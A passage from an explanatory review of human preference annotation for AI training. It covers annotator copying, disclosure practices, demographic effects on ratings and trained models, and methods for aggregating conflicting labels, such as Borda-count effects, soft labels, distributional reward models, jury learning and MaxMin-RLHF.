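An annotator can paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. The developer then pays human rates for AI feedback and records it as human judgement. Kirk and colleagues discouraged PRISM's participants from using a language model to write their survey answers, but participants could still have used one.

The usual quality checks are poorly suited to catching annotators who copy a model's answers. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), people and six language models extracted details from research papers, such as how each study had recruited its annotators. Two people working separately gave the same answer 79.2% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the team's final answers, settled after discussion, 79.9% of the time and individual people's original answers 74.8% of the time. Extracting facts from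 papers differs from judging which answer is better, but on tasks like extraction, someone who copied a good model's answers could pass an agreement test about as easily as someone who did the work.

If many annotators copied answers from chatbots, their agreement rate would probably rise, which could make the dataset look better. In the TaP study, models agreed with one another more often than people did. Repeating items wouldn't necessarily reveal the copying, because a model may well make the same choice twice. A program that detects machine-written text can't help when annotators only click a button. Asking for a written reason gives the program text to check, but a chatbot can write the reason too.

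Records of how annotators work are more promising because they don't depend on the label. In the *Cicero* project, timing data showed that many workers were rushing through the training. A developer could look for annotators who finish long comparisons too quickly or copy text out of the window, though someone who copies slowly would escape both checks.

Undetected copying from chatbots would also undermine the comparisons between human and AI labels that developers use to decide whether they still need people. The comparisons would overstate how often the two agree, and any tendency chatbots share, such as favoring agreeable replies, would look like a human preference.

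### What developers disclose about their annotators

Outsiders can rarely check any of this for a commercial assistant. For *Decoding Alignment*, Ilias Chalkidis used ten questions to review the public documents for six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen). The documents mostly explained how the annotation task worked, such as whether people compared answers or edited them. They contained little about how developers selected and trained annotators, or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data. Xu and colleagues, summarising his findings, write that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. Chalkidis worries that omitting this information hides the labour involved.

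He covered documents up to August 2025, but the 2026 documents from Anthropic and OpenAI described earlier don't supply the missing information either. A developer may have chosen its annotators carefully without publishing how, but nobody outside the company can tell which of Coyne's jobs they were doing. Coyne warns that a developer could select people who agree with it, then present its assistant's behaviour as the verdict of independent people, and so appear less responsible for the result than it is.

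Academic researchers disclose more, but their reporting is patchy too. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to examine 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The table shows how often the papers reported each detail.

| Detail | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labelled | 86.0% |
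| Annotation guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

A reader can therefore usually learn whether a study used "experts" or "crowdworkers", but not whether anyone taught them the task. The true rates may be lower, because the team searched for papers that mentioned annotation in the title or abstract, and those papers may describe it more fully than others. Recruitment and expertise were also among the details the human coders agreed on less, so the top two figures are less certain than they look.

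Reporting on annotation improved steadily from 2018 to 2021. In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist brought a substantial immediate improvement, and reporting has improved more slowly since then. They suggest that it may have formalised habits that researchers were already adopting. Studies that used people to evaluate models reported less, including about recruitment, training and pay, than studies that built datasets.

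## Does an annotator's background change the trained model?

People who say that annotators' backgrounds affect a model often combine three claims that each need separate evidence: social groups label the same answers differently, models trained on different groups' labels behave differently, and assistants in public use resemble their annotators. For example, men and women might rate answers differently on average, but by too little to change a trained model. An assistant might also resemble young graduates because they wrote much of the text it learned from in pre-training, regardless of who labelled its answers later.

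### Do groups rate the same answers differently?

Groups of annotators can be compared fairly only if they judge the same material, but PRISM's participants chose their own topics. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and found that some groups raised certain topics significantly more often than others, although people of varied backgrounds wrote about every topic. If one group gave lower scores, the reason may be that its members asked harder questions.

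Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, avoided this problem by drawing every participant's items at random from one pool. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers and rated, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" on a five-point scale, whether each was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped and helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings.

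The researchers then estimated the effect of each personal trait while holding the others constant. The table lists every significant difference. The last column converts each odds ratio into the share of the group that would agree with a statement if half of the comparison group did.

| Group (compared with) | Quality | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (women) | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
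| Men (women) | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives (liberals) | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives (liberals) | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black participants (White) | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black participants (White) | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
| Ages 51–60 (18–30) | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

Ali and colleagues describe the first result as men rating answers "18% less toxic". This is an 18% difference in odds, or about five percentage points when opinion is evenly split, so the effect is smaller than it sounds. They also report in their abstract that conservatives rated emotional awareness 27.9% higher, but in the supplement's tables 27.9% is the figure for sensitivity and 27.1% is the figure for emotional awareness.

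The team tested 70 such differences, so three or four would probably have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance. Seven passed, most with p-values well below 5%. The weakest of the seven was between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness (p = 0.01). Living in Germany instead of the United States made no significant difference to any of the five qualities.

Black participants rated toxicity and stereotyping almost exactly as White participants did, so their higher ratings elsewhere don't seem to reflect a general habit of agreeing with statements. Ali and colleagues connect the difference to research suggesting that Black Americans pay closer attention to emotional nuance. This explanation is possible, but the ratings alone can't confirm it.

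These differences don't carry over consistently to other material. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) analysed existing ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were. Black annotators' ratings averaged about a fifth of a point above the overall average on a five-point scale, while men and women gave nearly identical ratings. In Ali and colleagues' toxicity ratings, men and women differed, but Black and White participants did not.

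The subject matter may explain this. Every prompt in Ali and colleagues' study concerned gender, and many were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Demographics* that group effects seem strongest when a text concerns the group itself, citing research on LGBTQ annotators and homophobic comments. A gender gap on insults to women is therefore weak evidence of a gender gap on messages about grief or debt.

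### What a group label says about one annotator

Members of the same group also disagreed with one another a great deal. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and it was 0.38 among both men and women. A single conservative annotator's ratings would therefore mostly reflect that person's own view, not one that conservatives share.

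Orlikowski and colleagues tested how much demographic information helps predict individual ratings. They combined five datasets containing 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators, who had judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. The safety ratings came from DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations with about 100 ratings each. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict how a given annotator would rate a text. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

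When the annotators were familiar but the texts were new, demographic details improved the predictions a little and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographic details to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. When the annotators were new, demographic details barely helped.

The small gain for familiar annotators was misleading. It came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, such as the only Asian woman aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree. Their descriptions identified them individually, like another ID number. The details brought no consistent gain for annotators who shared a profile with many others.

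This doesn't contradict the group differences in the table, because two groups can differ without the difference helping to predict any one person's verdict. Suppose 45% of men and 50% of women call an answer toxic, and the annotators are half men and half women. Someone who guesses an annotator's verdict without knowing their gender should always guess "not toxic", and will be right 52.5% of the time. Someone who knows the gender should still guess "not toxic" for men and can guess either way for women, so they will also be right 52.5% of the time.

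This evidence is limited because the annotators all lived in the United States and were not choosing between two answers, and because the researchers used only the four traits that all five datasets had in common. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a 2023 study that found the reverse, that demographics improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse. Still, a developer who wants to predict how individual annotators will label new answers should first collect more labels from each of them and expect less from a longer questionnaire about their backgrounds.

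### Seven models trained on different groups' labels

A gap between groups that is too small to predict one person's rating could still change a model, because training combines many ratings and can enlarge a slight leaning, as the sycophancy calculations showed. Ali and colleagues tested this by using DPO to train separate versions of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different groups' ratings. Within each comparison, they used the same number of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

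| Comparison | Measure | Average difference across seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on women's ratings, minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Trained on liberals' ratings, minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| Trained on White participants' ratings, minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant. A difference of 0.049 means that GPT-4o-mini classified about five more answers per hundred as emotionally aware. Each effect was limited to the quality the annotators had rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's made no significant difference to emotional awareness.

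Whether these effects are small depends on the comparison. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, and choosing between men's and women's ratings made about a seventh as much difference. But training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised emotional awareness by only 0.083, so differences of 0.046 and 0.049 are more than half as large as the effect of training.

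Using seven models guards against a quirk of any one model, but all seven were trained on ratings from the same people, so a quirk of that sample could affect every model. Only 138 participants were Black, and each rated five answers, so their training set held at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Models trained on ratings from two random groups of 138 people would also differ somewhat. Ali and colleagues did not make this comparison, which would have shown how much of the difference to attribute to ethnicity.

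The study also used unusual material. One uncensored model, Wizard-Vicuna-7B, wrote all the answers that participants rated. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, or to promote equality. The seven models they trained were also uncensored, so they had more toxicity to remove than a commercial assistant would. "Emotional awareness" meant identifying and considering the user's emotions, but the prompts came from tests of bias and harmful behaviour, not from people seeking comfort.

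GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time, but the experts checked only 50 answers, so the margin of error is about 10 points either way. The grader's mistakes mostly cancel out if they affect both models in a comparison equally, but not if its scores reflect one group's idea of emotional awareness.

### Why generous ratings can produce a lower-scoring model

Black and conservative participants rated the answers higher for emotional awareness than White and liberal participants did, but the models trained on Black and conservative participants' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues attribute the differences between models to groups judging harm and emotional quality differently. That doesn't explain why higher ratings led to models with lower scores.

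DPO learns from which of two answers is rated higher, not from how high the ratings are. Suppose one participant rates a curt answer 2 and a warm answer 4, while a more generous participant rates them 3 and 5. Both prefer the warm answer, so both produce the same training pair. Adding a point to every rating raises the group's average but doesn't change what the model learns.

Generous raters can also provide less information. If a third participant finds both answers fairly considerate and gives each a 4, the model can't learn from her ratings that the warm answer is better. A group that rates many answers highly will produce more of these ties, so its model may move less from its starting point and end up with a lower score.

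The groups may also value different things. Some participants might consider encouragement or plain advice emotionally aware, while others might look for an answer that names the user's feelings. A model trained on the first group's ratings would learn to encourage people. If GPT-4o-mini doesn't count that as emotional awareness, the low score would reflect a disagreement between the group and the grader about what emotional awareness is.

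The experiment can't separate these explanations. A simple follow-up would show answers from both models to Black and White participants, or to conservatives and liberals, without identifying which model wrote each answer. If each group preferred the model trained on its own ratings, the lower scores would reflect the grader's preferences more than the quality of the models.

### Finer scales and kept disagreements

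Ali and colleagues also varied how they prepared the ratings, and some of these changes made a bigger difference than the choice of group. For these comparisons, they used everyone's toxicity ratings. The figures show the change in toxicity from the untrained models, so a more negative number is better.

| Preparation of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, all ratings kept | −0.242 |
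| Three-point scale, all ratings kept | −0.225 |
| Agree or disagree only | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One participant's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

The five-point scale worked about 22% better than the two-point one, which is some evidence that finer scales improve the trained model as well as the dataset. But the researchers created the coarser ratings by merging categories from the five-point scale, rather than asking people to rate answers on coarser scales. For the two-point version they also dropped every "neutral", so it had fewer ratings as well as coarser ones. The five-point scale's advantage over the three-point scale is less certain. The paper reports nearly the same p-value (0.014) for a difference of 0.017 as for one of 0.044, and calls only the smaller difference marginal, so one p-value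 may be a misprint.

The poor result for full agreement has a similar problem. Participants' ratings differed on about 85% of the 1,761 answers, so requiring full agreement would have left roughly 260 answers to train on. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that this rule leaves fewer examples, but they didn't train a model on 260 randomly chosen answers for comparison. The change of −0.039 could be largely due to the lack of data.

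Averaging probably beat majority voting because the ratings often had no majority. Each answer had about three raters. If two raters disagreed, or three chose three different points on the five-point scale, the vote was tied. The researchers broke ties at random, so majority voting did hardly better than using one participant's rating. Data size can't explain why averaging did better, since both methods give one label per answer.

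Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal and that suppressing minority views weakens training, but their figures give only limited support for this. Averaging reduces a split opinion to a single number, just as a vote does, yet it worked about as well as keeping every rating. The result may just mean that training on three noisy ratings works better than training on one.

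The final experiment compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that has the model write several answers to a prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. The training data combined toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO reduced toxicity by 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. This was a single comparison on small models, so it doesn't show which method is better in general.

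DPO on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, which wasn't significantly different from the 0.083 gained by training on emotional-awareness ratings. The models were uncensored and the prompts were hostile, and GPT-4o-mini seems to have often rated an answer as emotionally aware once it was no longer abusive. An assistant that is already polite needs to learn something harder, and we can learn little from this experiment about which annotators could teach it.

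### When the answers are too similar

A varied group of annotators can only influence a model if the answers they compare differ in ways they disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If both candidate answers say that healing takes time, the labels can't record these preferences, however carefully the developer chose the annotators.

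Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, found that this happens often. They used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from concern with economic and physical security ("survival") to individual self-expression. They drew sets of four answers to 60 everyday prompts from each of 21 models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned traditional, and 30% contained one that leaned towards survival values. Making the models' word choice more random didn't reliably help.

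They then tested what a model could learn from such answers. They kept PRISM's prompts and original answers but replaced the human scores with choices by GPT-4o, which always picked the answer closer to one chosen value. This imitates the extreme case where every annotator wants the same thing. Even so, models trained on these choices beat their original versions on that value only about half the time, no better than chance. None of the four training methods they tried, including DPO, worked.

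When the researchers simply asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and with a survival-oriented one to 53%. Models fine-tuned on choices between these answers beat their original versions about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so these figures don't show that real people would notice the change. But GPT-4o judged both sets of answers, so the difference must come from the answers.

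Ali and colleagues told their model to answer as a Republican or an empathetic person, which gave participants more varied answers than an ordinary preference dataset would. The choice of annotators may therefore matter less in ordinary training than it did in their experiment.

Zhang and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It has nearly six times as many comparisons as HelpSteer3-Preference, although Lambert describes the HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the typical annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. Researchers can therefore compare groups on the same prompts and study individual annotators. Orlikowski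 and colleagues' results suggest that studying individuals is more informative.

### Whom do finished models resemble?

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed nationally representative samples in the same five countries, 15,000 people in total. Each person saw 20 of the 60 prompts and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers to express opposite values or a balance between them, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3. People's choices varied widely within every country. The 21 models' answers in English almost all leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores.

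The other 59% may still like what assistants write. The main analysis left out every case in which a person chose the ordinary Llama answer, and a person who likes a traditional answer best may still be content with a secular one. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

The survey can't show where the lean comes from. Possible sources include annotators, pre-training text, developers' guidelines, and training data written by other models. To find out whether annotators are responsible, a researcher would need to know who the annotators were and compare two versions of the same model trained on different people's labels. Developers of the leading assistants don't publish the information this requires.

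Comparing models before and after they learn to follow instructions offers a partial substitute. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that language models' opinions matched those of some American groups better than others. Occhipinti and colleagues built on that work by comparing the predictions of 23 open models with annotators' ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. For each text, they measured how close a model's predicted spread of ratings came to a group's actual spread, on a scale from 0 (opposite extremes) to 1 (identical). When the models weren't told whose view to take, they came closest to White and college-educated annotators.

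The White–Black gap was 0.089 in models that were only pre-trained and 0.047 in versions tuned to follow instructions. The tuning, which may include preference data, therefore didn't create the gap and may have narrowed it. The sizes of the gaps are uncertain because they shrank when the researchers adjusted for the number of annotators in each group. Pre-trained models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, while most tuned versions were closest to the youngest. A young workforce like InstructGPT's could produce such a shift, but so could other parts of the tuning.

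### Asking a model to stand in for a group

A developer whose annotators are all alike could try to fill the gaps by telling an AI judge to answer as, say, a Black woman with a college degree. Occhipinti and colleagues tested such instructions on the same models. The instructions improved the match with real annotators in 10 of the 11 pre-trained models. In tuned models, which developers would normally use as judges, the average effect was close to zero, but the effect differed by group. The instructions brought these models slightly closer to men and White annotators, and moved them away from women, Asian annotators and especially Black annotators, for whom the match fell by 0.033.

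The match worsened mostly in judgements of offensiveness, where it fell by 0.074 with Black annotators and by 0.087 with Black women. The models seem to have relied on stereotypes. Black annotators did find the comments more offensive than average, but telling the models to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by about 50% more than the real difference. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but telling a model to answer as a woman still raised its ratings.

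Larger models didn't respond better to the instructions. The study covers only open models and three tasks in English, and some of the human groups were small. In one published example, four men and four women had rated the comment. Even so, a developer who uses such instructions should recruit some real members of the group and check the results against their ratings.

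## How should conflicting labels be combined?

A developer with several labels for the same pair of answers has to turn them into one training signal. The rule for doing this is called aggregation, and it can decide which answer wins. Suppose ten annotators compare two replies to a user who has fallen out with her sister. Six slightly prefer reply A, by 1 point on a strength scale. Four strongly prefer reply B, by 3 points, because they think A pushes her to cut her sister off. A reward model trained on the ten choices puts A ahead by

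ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

The average strength of preference points the other way:

(6 × 1 − 4 × 3) / 10 = −0.6

By this measure, B leads by 0.6. Unlike the vote, the average reflects how strongly each person feels, but using it assumes that one person's 3 means the same as another's and that people with stronger feelings should have more influence. With either rule, a single reward score doesn't show whether annotators agreed.

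### What pooled choices leave out

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so their feedback trains the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. The paper calls users' incomes "hidden context" because the reward model has no information about them. Annotators' identities are usually hidden context too.

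Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count, provided there is enough data and every pair is compared equally often. An answer's Borda score is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so it scores 0.6. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so it scores 0.7. The reward model ranks B first, although most annotators prefer A to B. If the developer had left out C, A would have won. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a recent proof that reweighting the training penalty can make the ranking follow majority preferences, but reweighting wouldn't help the students who need the grant.

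Choices do carry some information about how strong preferences are if people waver. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who prefers A by 1 point picks it 73% of the time, and someone who prefers B by 3 points picks B 95% of the time. In the sister example, A would then get 46% of the choices, and B would lead by 0.17 points. But if everyone's preferences were twice as strong, people would waver less and A would win again with 53%, even though the average preference would now favour B by 1.2 points.

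Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much this can cost. They divide the best average satisfaction any assistant could achieve by the satisfaction a training method achieves, and call the worst case the method's distortion. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and s measures how sharply people's choices depend on it. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

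(s / 2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

When s is 5, people pick a perfect answer over a worthless one 99% of the time, but the limit is still about 2.5, which means that in the worst case users get only 40% of the satisfaction they could have had. RLHF and DPO have worse guarantees, especially when training limits how far the assistant can drift from the starting model.

An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, comes close to the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. These results describe worst cases, which real data may not resemble, and they concern averages. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey and Tamez, 2026) points out that the guarantee doesn't extend to subgroups. Giving each group its own mix doesn't solve this when one user belongs to several groups.

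A developer can ask annotators how strongly they feel, but some may exaggerate to get their way. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using the time people take to choose, since strong preferences tend to produce quick decisions. In theory, this recovers the average preference even from anonymous choices, but annotators may also choose quickly because they didn't read the answers.

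### Votes and averages

A majority vote records only the winning label, so training treats a 6–4 split like a 10–0 one. Majority voting works well when a question has a right answer and annotators make independent mistakes. If five annotators are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time.

The developer can give more weight to the votes of more reliable annotators. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes the Dawid and Skene model, which estimates how well each annotator identifies the true label. In a simple version with two possible labels, an annotator who is right with probability a gets a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)). One annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20 and narrowly outvotes five who are right 60% of the time, whose weights total 2.03. On questions of value, the same method could do harm, because it would treat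 people who consistently disagree with the majority as unreliable.

Averaging ratings preserves strength, but some people score everything high and others spread their scores widely. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested a correction on 1,394 PRISM participants. A shared reward model scores each answer, and a separate line for each person converts that score into a predicted rating:

rating = slope × reward + offset

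A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so the method pulls each person's line towards the average line, and pulls harder when the estimate is less certain. This reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 to 23.3 points on PRISM's scale. Most of the gain came from learning which people tend to give high or low scores.

The correction left the model's accuracy at choosing between two answers unchanged at 68.3%, because shifting or stretching one person's scores doesn't change their order. The method can make ratings more comparable before a developer averages them, but it can't determine which answer is better. The developer also couldn't use demographics instead of individual corrections, since only gender, out of six traits, had a significant effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in offsets.

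### Keeping every label

Voting and averaging can both erase minority views, as Ali and colleagues warn. Instead of choosing a winner, a developer can put the pair into the training data ten times, six with A preferred and four with B. Soft labels record the same split as a single target of 60% for A. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each side, so two votes for A, one for B and one tie give a soft label of 62.5%. If p is the predicted probability that an annotator chooses A, the average penalty under either method is

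−0.6 × ln(p) − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

which is lowest when p is 0.6. The methods can still train differently. In image-labelling experiments, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, found that feeding in individual votes worked better when each image had only a few, and equally well when it had many.

Evidence on soft labels from text classification is mixed. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studied arguments that leave something unstated. With soft labels, a model found 71% of the implicit cases, up from 61%. These were the cases annotators disagreed about most. The training objective also changed, so the gain may not be due to soft labels alone. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) studied sexist comments in Arabic and found that soft labels had more effect on which cases a model and its annotators agreed on than on how closely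 they agreed overall.

Training on every label gave less encouraging results on preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. By its definition, annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on either the majority label or every label. On MultiPref pairs where people agreed, the majority-trained model gave the chosen answer an average probability of 79%, and the model trained on every label gave it 67%. The second model was also less confident on ties, so training on every label had lowered its confidence in general, and neither model could distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones.

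### Scores with a spread

An ordinary reward model may give the same middling score to an answer that everyone finds mediocre and to one that half the annotators love and half hate. A distributional reward model can separate them, because it predicts a range of scores for each answer. In the simplest version, it outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean A − mean B) / √(SD A² + SD B²))

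where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the means are 2 and 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If both are 2, A wins only 64% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues trained such models on every label, including ties and strengths. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than an agreed one, where guessing scores 50%. Ordinary reward models scored between 40% and 49%. The mean-and-spread version scored 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. It picked the preferred answer about as often as an ordinary model did. A version that predicted the full distribution of 1-to-5 ratings scored 65% on HelpSteer2. A developer could use these models to choose pairs for human review, but the models would miss many contested pairs.

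The spread can also make training more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's 2022 data without telling them which labels were about helpfulness and which about harmlessness, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. An ordinary model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range reduced this to 20% for one distributional model and 13% for another, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two points. Without this rule, both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one. The rule might also penalise a frank reply that helps most people but upsets a few.

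### A model of each annotator

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets the developer choose whose judgements count. The system uses a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280, and learns to predict how each person in the pool would rate a new comment. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of these averages.

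Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for this task. Their juries included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original dataset would have supplied, and changed 14% of the verdicts. The system's predictions for individual jurors were off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

A similar system for preference data would need annotator IDs, a fair number of labels from each person, and enough people in every group the developer wants on the jury. Taking the median protects against poor predictions for a few jurors, but not against a mistake the system makes about most of them. The system also gives a lot of power to whoever picks the jury, although that choice is at least visible.

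### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) groups annotators by their choices. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on its annotators' choices and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During reinforcement learning, it finds the group the assistant currently serves worst and trains the assistant to raise that group's reward.

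Suppose one answer is worth 9 to 80% of people and 2 to the rest, while another is worth 6 to the 80% and 5 to the rest. The first has the higher average, 7.6 against 5.8, but MaxMin picks the second because its lowest score is 5 rather than 2.

In the experiments, GPT-4 played two groups of annotators with opposed preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, this fell to 42%, worse than guessing. One comparison measured how often each method's answers beat the starting model's. With the ten-to-one imbalance, ordinary RLHF won 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. MaxMin won 57.5% and 60%, but its training data seems to have come from equal groups. Ordinary RLHF with equal groups won 56% and 52%, so much of the minority's gain could have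 come from balancing the data.

These results come from a 7-billion-parameter model and 50 test prompts, with GPT-4 as judge. Real annotators may not fall into two distinct groups. Bradley–Terry scores also have no natural zero, so adding ten points to all of one group's scores leaves its preferences unchanged but can change which group looks worst off. *MPO* (2025) also notes that MaxMin has practical limitations. Even if MaxMin works as intended, it gives the most protection to the group that is hardest to please, regardless of what that group wants.

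### Personalisation

A developer can avoid some conflicts by learning what each user likes instead of taking a vote. One person can then get short answers and another long ones. This requires several choices from each user, and current reward models aren't very good at it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested them on pairs of answers that were equally good in general but differed in how well they suited a particular user, and the best models struggled. Better scores on such tests may not lead to better assistants. Raj cites work on a personalised benchmark in which reward models' accuracy correlated only weakly (0.08 to 0.31) with how well the resulting assistants did.

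Personalisation is also a poor way to settle disagreements about whether the user is right, because a user who always prefers replies that take her side would get more of them.

### When several answers are acceptable

All these methods start from labels that record which answer is better, or by how much. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, instead asked which answers were acceptable. Twenty Malaysian participants judged AI answers to 107 prompts about local life. Each prompt had three answers and was judged by three people, who could accept any number of them. In one of the paper's examples, the date of Malaysia's independence could reasonably be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

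On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to two or more of the three judges. Chua and colleagues argue that training towards a single winner would discard this "hidden consensus". However, participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each judge had accepted each answer independently with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two such answers. The 79% figure is therefore evidence that people accepted most answers, but not that they agreed on particular ones.

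The comparison of win counts is also unreliable. Answer A won 57 prompts and B won 36, although participants accepted B slightly more often overall. The rule for breaking ties may have produced A's lead, since 44 prompts had no unique winner.

In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one answer, which matters for collecting data because a forced choice would have hidden it. The study didn't train a model, and a reward model only scores the losing answer lower. If two answers start out equally likely and one's reward is 0.41 higher, RLHF with a drift penalty β of 1 makes that answer 1.5 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.1, it becomes 58 times as likely, and users would almost never see the alternative.

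### Should developers preserve disagreement?

Xu and colleagues argue that developers should preserve real differences of opinion for their own sake, and not just because doing so can improve predictions. They exclude errors such as misclicks but admit that these are hard to separate from real differences in practice. *Diverging Preferences* offers some support. It examined samples of contested pairs and found that length played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively.

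But the researchers inferred these causes from the answers rather than asking the annotators. If an annotator clicked carelessly on a pair that differed in length, the disagreement would look like a difference in taste. Some labels also don't reflect a settled preference, so keeping them would leave noise in the data.

Even when the disagreement is real, an assistant has to respond. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court, which issues one binding ruling but records the dissenting opinions. An assistant can similarly give its advice and mention that reasonable people disagree. Developers can also set a fixed policy for contested cases, such as having the assistant ask a question when a request is ambiguous.

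AI judges may undermine such policies. Zhang and colleagues found that one judge picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed, about as often as in pairs where they agreed. In five of six ambiguous cases where one model asked for clarification, the judge preferred the other reply. Training on that judge's labels could teach an assistant to stop asking for clarification.

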